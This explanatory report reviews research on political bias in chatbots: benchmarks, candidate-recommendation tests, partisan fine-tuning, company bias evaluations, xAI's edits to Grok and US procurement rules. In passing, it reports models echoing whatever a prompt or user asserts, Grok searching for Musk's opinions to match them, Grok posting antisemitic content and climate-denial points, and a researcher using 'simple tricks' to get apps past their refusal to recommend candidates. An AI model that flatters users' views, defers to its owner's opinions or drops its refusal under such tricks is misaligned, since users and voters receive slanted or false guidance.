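Gemini's result is not obviously ideal. Gemini was the only model to give both sides on conquering territory for resources, which many people would consider a failure of judgment. A score that rewards any mention of two sides doesn't distinguish fairness from an unwillingness to reject bad ideas.

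### Swedish issues and Swedish parties

The US tests measure political leaning on a two-party scale. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Chalmers University report, adapts IssueBench to Sweden, where eight parties sit in parliament. It combines 97 proposals from Swedish voting quizzes, and ten that the researchers added, with 77 writing tasks and three framings. The resulting 24,717 prompts went to six models in July and August 2026, and 146,350 of the 148,302 requests produced usable text.

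Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the texts from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), and the average for each proposal became the model's position. The parties' positions on the 97 quiz proposals were already on nearly the same scale, from complete disagreement (−2) to complete agreement (+2), but with no neutral option. This table gives the average distance between the models and four of the parties, running from left to right:

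| | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the center-left Social Democrats, but Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates. The differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. Four of the models were about equally far from the socialist Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

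This supports the headline that most chatbots stay near the Swedish middle, but less strongly than it seems to. A model that wrote only neutral text would be 1 point from a party that agreed with a proposal and 2 points from a party that completely agreed. Its average distance from each party would therefore be between 1 and 2, like every number in the table. GPT comes close to this, since on 77 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts were neutral.

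The other models may have ended up in the middle because they tended to support whatever was proposed. When the prompt was neutral, none of the six wrote mostly against any proposal. The five models other than Grok wrote in favor of both introducing a third legal gender (an average of +0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). They also tended to support prison sentences for children (+0.63).

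Bruinsma and colleagues accept that the wording and choice of proposals may partly explain the lack of opposition. One prompt they give as an example of a neutral one asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that argues for whatever the prompt proposes will look centrist if the proposals come from both sides. The researchers also had not finished checking Gemini's labels against human ones.

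Grok's difference from the rest is easier to trust, because all six models received the same prompts. A habit of agreeing cannot explain why Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported repealing the act (+1.92). Grok also wrote in favor of requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged almost zero, and it was more supportive than the others of banning burqas in public.

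### Decisions in a role-play

*PoliticsBench*, the role-play test that placed every model except Grok on the left, has models make decisions instead of writing essays. Each of its 20 stories, on subjects such as unionizing at work, has four stages. The model reacts to a conflict, weighs competing loyalties, states under a deadline what it will not give up, and explains what it sacrificed. Three other language models grade how strongly each response expresses five liberal and five conservative values, and the grades combine into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

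Seven models scored between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its score varied so much between stories that the average was not significantly different from zero. As a check, the judges also graded a deliberately balanced text and gave it about +15, so zero is not the neutral point. Relative to that text, the seven models were 9 to 23 points to the left, and Grok was 23 points to the right. These adjusted figures are approximate because they rely on a single balanced text.

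The stories may also lead the model toward a particular answer. In one, the model's city becomes a sanctuary city for immigrants, and a friend says, "We must protect our neighbors." A model that tends to agree with the people it talks to would sound liberal in response. Testing versions that start with a conservative friend would show how much of the lean comes from this tendency to agree.

### Naming a candidate

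The largest gap between two chatbots appeared in a test by Convovo, a design studio led by Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes TechCrunch's report on the test. Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, both with access to web search, whom to vote for in each race. It instructed them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding".

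林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts from Convovo's published data. Each model answered three times for each of 479 races:

| Answers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

The widely reported figures, 97% for Democrats from GPT and 92% for Republicans from Grok, leave out refusals and other answers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) therefore overstates the result in its title. When all answers are counted, Grok chose a Republican 66% of the time and GPT chose a Democrat 75% of the time. Still, when the models did choose, their choices hardly depended on the district's political leaning. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican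 in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok's main exceptions were races in which the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

The two models also used different sources. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok often used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but its search results also included posts on X in 41% of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democratic candidate. It searched more for candidates' views on health care and abortion, while Grok searched more for their views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

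Parikh then turned off web search for 30 races and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races and a Republican in one. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a larger run of all 479 races, also without search but with names and parties listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT.

Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in the model's weights, its internal numbers, while Grok's comes from its searches. The conclusion about GPT is reasonable, but the one about Grok is less certain because three choices are too few to tell which way it leans without search. As 林 points out, the larger run also changed both the access to search and the information in the prompt. And since Grok writes its own search terms, a preference in the model could affect what it finds.

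Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers had not written and could not read. These could include instructions from the company, so Grok's choices may not come from the trained model alone.

OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested a developer interface with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. Convovo's own tests support this, since both consumer apps refused the same question. Parikh later used simple tricks to get the apps to make recommendations, which mostly matched the earlier ones. Some voters may get recommendations without such tricks, since McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms and getting facts about voting wrong.

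### Balanced in one test, partisan in another

OpenAI's models were the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one, and they chose Democrats almost every time in Convovo's. The tests used different versions of the models, so some of the contrast may reflect real changes between versions, but differences in the tasks alone could explain most of it.

Forcing a choice between two candidates has the strongest effect. A model with a slight but steady preference for Democrats could write a balanced essay on every issue and still name the Democrat in every race, because the answer can't show how weak the preference is. All 479 races offer the same two parties, so one preference can decide nearly all of them, and they are not separate tests of the model's politics.

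Miyazaki and Hall studied voting advice for Japan's 2026 election, in which voters choose among 11 parties, from the Communists on the far left to Sanseito on the far right. With this many parties, a moderate preference and an extreme one can lead to different recommendations.

When a chatbot searches the web, its answers reflect the politics of its sources as well as the model's own. Search can also change whether the model answers at all, as it seems to have done with Grok. Tests without search are therefore a better measure of the model, although many users get answers closer to those produced with search.

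The same model can give different answers in the consumer app than through the developer interface, because companies add their own instructions to the app and the app may also use a person's earlier conversations. Almost every test described here used the developer interface and started a new conversation each time. Bruinsma told Chalmers University of Technology that the team next wants to study the effect of a user's history. If models adapt to conservatives as strongly as they did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, regular users on the right may see a much weaker left lean than these tests measured.

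A model's apparent political leaning also depends on the country used for comparison. Bruinsma and colleagues think that models look left-leaning in the United States and centrist in Sweden partly because Swedish politics is further left, for instance on taxes and welfare. That is plausible, but the two tests used different issues and prompts. Researchers could isolate the effect of the country by comparing one set of texts, on issues that both countries debate, with the views of voters in each.

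Grok's results are the hardest to reconcile. Americans in Westwood and colleagues' study saw its answers as left-leaning, and Hall's Free Systems article *AI's Political Architecture* reports that people rated it the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. A year later, it was to the right of the other models in the Swedish study and mostly chose Republicans when Convovo tested it. Yet Grok 4.3, the version in the Swedish study, gave the Post mostly left-leaning answers in June 2026, so a change of version cannot explain the difference between those two results. The Post asked American questions and counted arguments, while the Swedish study compared Grok with other models, and a model can be to the right of its competitors and still left of center.

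### No base models to compare with

These tests make it likely that most chatbots lean left in ordinary writing as well as on quizzes. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of tuning, because they examine finished chatbots. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may write in favor of same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it, but they say they cannot rule out either explanation, or any other.

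Comparing many models does not separate the effect of alignment tuning from that of the training text. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East survey-style questions without giving them a persona. Their score combines the direction of a model's answers with how consistent they are. Most of the models leaned left or center-left, and neither a model's size nor whether it was open predicted its behavior well. The researchers infer that alignment strategy and the institutions behind a model matter more. But ruling out size and openness still leaves the training text as a possible explanation, because companies in different countries may all have trained on much of the same web text.

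Parikh's finding that GPT's preference is "in the weights" has the same limit, because every stage of training changes the weights.

*PoliticsBench* includes one pair of models that might show the effect of tuning, a Qwen model labeled "base" and one labeled as instruction-tuned. Their scores were almost the same, 25.7 and 26.1. If the first is a true base model, tuning hardly changed Qwen's politics in these stories. But a model with no tuning would struggle to play a role through four stages and then reflect on its performance, so the "base" model may already have been trained on instruction data.

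Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. A change in the web text available to AI companies would not have affected only one of them, so Grok's move probably reflects choices its developer made. Those choices could have involved the selection of training text, the tuning, the hidden instructions or the search tools, and testing the finished chatbot cannot show which.

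## Tuning toward neutrality or toward a chosen side

Most finished chatbots lean left, but developers can change that. Researchers have trained ordinary chatbots to be openly conservative, and companies have tried to make theirs neutral or, in xAI's case, less liberal.

### Building partisan models

Rozado ended the study of 11 political quizzes by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo into three new models. The training data for LeftWingGPT came from magazines such as The Atlantic, books by left-leaning writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to political questions. RightWingGPT's data came from the same kinds of sources on the right, including National Review and the books of Thomas Sowell. DepolarizingGPT's data came from the work of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and from machine-written answers meant to combine both sides' views.

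| Model | Pieces of text | Total length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train each model on its collection of text twice, which took only modest computing power. RightWingGPT's collection was about as long as 50 books, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a base model. On the quizzes, RightWingGPT moved right, LeftWingGPT moved left and DepolarizingGPT landed closer to the center.

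The training also changed the models' open-ended writing. In Rozado's European study, RightWingGPT's housing recommendations emphasized developers, construction and supply instead of rent control. Unlike ordinary chatbots, it had nuclear energy among its most frequent terms on energy policy. In the American version of the test, Rozado found that both partisan models' recommendations mostly matched their intended side.

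Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, had more limited success. They used DPO to tune two small models, Phi 3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos. Each statement appeared twice, once with the answer options in each order. To make a right-leaning model, they marked "agree" as the preferred answer to right-wing statements and "disagree" as the preferred answer to left-wing ones. Each answer was preferred equally often, so a model could not do well just by agreeing with everything.

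On statements from European voting quizzes, both models moved in the intended direction on most issues. The shift to the right was much larger than the shift to the left, which the researchers attribute to the fact that the models already leaned left. But when asked for opinionated summaries on four issues, almost all of the models still leaned left, though the right-tuned copies did so less strongly.

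The training data probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Rozado trained a model to write whole passages as a conservative would, while Weeber and colleagues trained theirs to choose between "agree" and "disagree", which does not necessarily teach a model to argue for the position it picks. DPO did change what the model wrote freely in *Value Drifts*, where the synthetic preference pairs were full replies on opposite sides. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) built similar data for *PoliTune*. They had Llama 3 70B write an instruction that a partisan post could answer, then a reply from the other party's point of view.

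The studies also used models of different sizes and measured success differently. RightWingGPT scored right of center on Rozado's quizzes, whereas the summaries written by Weeber and colleagues' models moved right without crossing the center. Together, the results show that tuning can reduce or reverse a left lean, but a developer who checks only quiz answers may overestimate the change.

### From English to other languages

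Weeber and colleagues tuned their models only in English, but the models' answers moved by similar amounts in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Before this tuning, they compared six models in the five languages and found few differences, mainly on the environment.

Gurgurov and colleagues found larger differences between languages. The models they tested leaned furthest toward the libertarian left in English, while some gave more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. The studies do not necessarily conflict, because Weeber and colleagues used widely spoken Western European languages and kept only models that gave fairly consistent answers. A model that understands Slovenian less well may answer more randomly, which would make it look more centrist. Tuning a model toward neutrality in English therefore probably carries over to French or German, but developers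 would need to check other languages separately.

### A model that can speak for every party

In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model represent several parties accurately instead of giving it one position. They used about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for smartvote, a voting advice application. Each prompt named a party, a language and an issue. They trained the model to prefer a comment by a candidate from that party over a comment on the same issue by a candidate from another party.

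They trained Llama 3 8B with a method called ORPO, which combines imitation and preference optimization in one step:

loss = imitation loss − λ × log σ(log[odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

Training minimizes the loss. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. If both comments are equally likely, σ is 0.5. As the model learns to favor the comment from the named party, σ approaches 1 and the second term approaches zero.

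Without this training, ChatGPT's answers were almost identical for every party. Its answer to whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities was yes, even for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The ORPO model's answer for that party was that promoting low-achieving pupils "is not the solution". Its answers for different parties had an average wording overlap of 0.24, about half of ChatGPT's. It scored 0.64 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing (higher is better), compared with 0.38 for the same model after SFT alone and 0.24 for ChatGPT.

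An annotator preferred the ORPO model's answers about 60% of the time, mostly because they were more accurate, though often less nuanced. The researchers also used the model to write one answer per party and had GPT-4o combine these into a balanced overview. This works only if the model can represent each party fairly, since a summary of near-identical liberal answers would still be liberal.

These experiments show that tuning does not always push models left. They do not refute Hagendorff's narrower argument that *harmless and honest* models must lean left. Rozado measured RightWingGPT's politics but not its harmlessness or honesty, and Weeber and colleagues say they evaluated only political opinions.

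### OpenAI's test for political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics. On immigration, the most charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", the neutral version is about the border's role in security and the economy, and the most charged conservative version includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

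GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view with charged language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user did not ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Of the older models, o3 scored 0.138 at worst and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Emotionally charged questions produced more, and the liberal ones had a larger effect than the conservative ones.

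These scores measure the amount of bias the grader found, but not its political direction. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect, which suggests that the models echoed liberal users more readily, not that they leaned left by default. Edwards (2025) similarly argues in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI's talk of objectivity does not match what its paper describes. Several of the five categories concern how ChatGPT treats the user or talks about itself.

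OpenAI also applied the grader to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is hard to compare with results from other tests because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political and a tenth of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01%. The test also leaves out web search.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

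A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test that compares answers to opposing requests. One prompt might ask for an essay in favor of the Democrats' health care policy and the other for an essay in favor of the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, covering essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether a model gives both sides similarly detailed and helpful answers:

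| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The top four scores are too close to rank. GPT-5 may have scored lower partly because it was tested without a system prompt, while the Claude models had one that told them to be even-handed. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect the result.

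A second measure was how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Grok 4 in 34%. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

A high score for even-handedness means a model helps both sides about equally when they ask. The model may still favor one side on open questions. Grok 4, for example, scored 96%, although xAI had been pushing Grok's default answers to the right a few months earlier.

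Anthropic also trains Claude toward this goal. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones. But Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the same model with and without this training, so the training's effect is unknown.

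### When a company grades its own model

Each company chose the questions, defined bias and used its own models as graders. A grader that leans left may rate a mildly liberal answer as neutral, and a model trained toward a company's definition of fairness will probably score well on a test built on that definition.

Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. Two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar test agreed with one another only 85% of the time. These results make blatant favoritism toward Claude unlikely, but they don't show that the judgments are correct, because GPT-5 and Claude may share political blind spots.

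The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on whether the grader penalizes evasive answers.

Meta had described Llama 4 much more favorably when it announced the model in April 2025. It said leading models had historically leaned left because of the training data available on the internet. In Meta's own tests, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean about half as often. The 9% refusal rate that Anthropic measured came from different prompts, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they do show how much a company's result depends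 on the test it chooses.

### How xAI changed Grok

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has often complained that Grok's answers were too "woke". xAI can respond by training the model differently or rewriting the system prompt. A CivAI co-founder told Fortune (2025) that a new prompt changes a chatbot's behavior quickly without a full update.

xAI has used training as well. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* reports on internal documents that told the company's data annotators to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One of the sample prompts asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. These documents show what xAI wanted but not how far the training moved the model.

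The effect of the system prompt is easier to measure. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through Grok's developer interface, using the prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that with the prompt of May 16, 2025, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of July 6, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, Grok linked the left to more violent incidents.

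By July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on the government and the economy, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A general instruction to be politically incorrect therefore did not move every answer to the right. Some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance.

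The Times also tested a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that most of Grok's rightward shift that summer came from the system prompt, not the trained model.

The July change to the instructions also led Grok to post antisemitic comments and invoke Hitler. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok's training and the material it collects from elsewhere probably played a role. xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction and then brought it back on July 15.

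When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and tried to match it, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). Other political influences on Grok came from instructions, but this one apparently came from the trained model's reasoning and its search tool. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

Later comparisons are between different versions of the model, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of instructions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares 250 Grok 3 conversations about abortion from February 2026 with 250 Grok 4.3 conversations from July. With strongly liberal users, the average stance score fell from 9.24 to 4.41, but with moderately liberal users it was 5.05 both times. The new version may adapt to users differently without having changed its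 default position, but the data can't confirm this because every February conversation indicated the user's politics.

xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its articles on politicians with Wikipedia's. Where Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban, Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A political text classifier put the chance that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 100% for Grokipedia's. But the added phrase describes DeWine's views, not the writer's, so such a confident verdict says as much about the classifier as about Grokipedia.

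### The federal order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. It does not apply to chatbots that companies sell to the public. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's example of an ideological dogma, "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

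Under the order, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Read literally, this does not cover an unintended left lean that comes from the training text. It might also allow a partisan system prompt if the developer showed it to users. The broader requirement that models be neutral could still apply in both cases.

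On December 11, 2025, the White House budget director issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), telling agencies how to carry out the order. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report answers that violate the principles.

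Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. An agency can also ask about tuning, system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. The memo gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example of such a test. Vought advises against demanding a model's weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

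The memo sets no passing score and no required test, so two agencies could judge the same model differently. It also drops the order's reference to DEI. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that "woke" appears only in the order's title and that the guidance reads like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts.

Agencies were still putting the rules into practice in late 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, while formal rulemaking continued. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause after public comments. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and must supply their testing methods on request.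 The government also reserves the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content".

On October 20, the Pentagon sent its own buyers templates and contract language and told them compliance was mandatory. Harper reports that military offices can adapt the wording to each purchase. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

### Should a chatbot be neutral?

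Companies defend neutrality mainly as a way to protect users' independence and earn their trust. Anthropic argues that users are not free to form their own judgments when a model makes a more persuasive case for one side. Harrison (2025) reports that more users trust a model's answers when a prompt makes the answers more neutral.

People may trust a model that is inaccurate, though, and a model can sound balanced by giving weak claims too much space. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who found that a new version of Grok was promoting fringe views, which earlier versions had not done. Asked about this, Grok replied that xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral could amplify minority views. That reply is weak evidence of what xAI did, but Grok's climate answers do show the risk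 of giving fringe views too much space.

People can disagree about where the middle is on questions of values. For example, most Americans favor higher taxes on high incomes. An answer that gives both sides equal space is therefore less favorable to an increase than the public is, but an answer that matched public opinion would take a side. The middle also differs between countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic both focused on American politics.

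For now, the companies mostly set the midpoint. OpenAI's staff wrote the reference answers that guided its grading rules, and Anthropic's staff wrote Claude's traits. Outside tests can also depend on these choices. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tries to detect when someone has given a chatbot slanted instructions. It uses xAI's system prompt for Grok 4 as its neutral baseline, so it can detect a change from the company's settings but not a lean already in them.

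Government rules move some of this power to officials. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and worried that the government might use the phrase to reject vendors over content it dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shortened clause still leaves some room for this, though less than earlier drafts did.

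One alternative is to let users choose. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that adjust ChatGPT's tone and instructions without changing the facts, and feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum. Stammbach and colleagues suggest that a company could offer a model with an openly stated leaning, or let users control it. That would be more transparent than a hidden lean, but it could also give people only arguments they already accept, and the company would still have to pick a default.

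They also propose broad overviews of the parties' positions, which don't require a single midpoint, though someone still has to decide whose positions to include. Their method works well in Switzerland, where several parties share power. In the United States, an overview of the two main parties' positions would poorly represent the populists in Echelon Insights' survey, who side with the left on economics and the right on culture.
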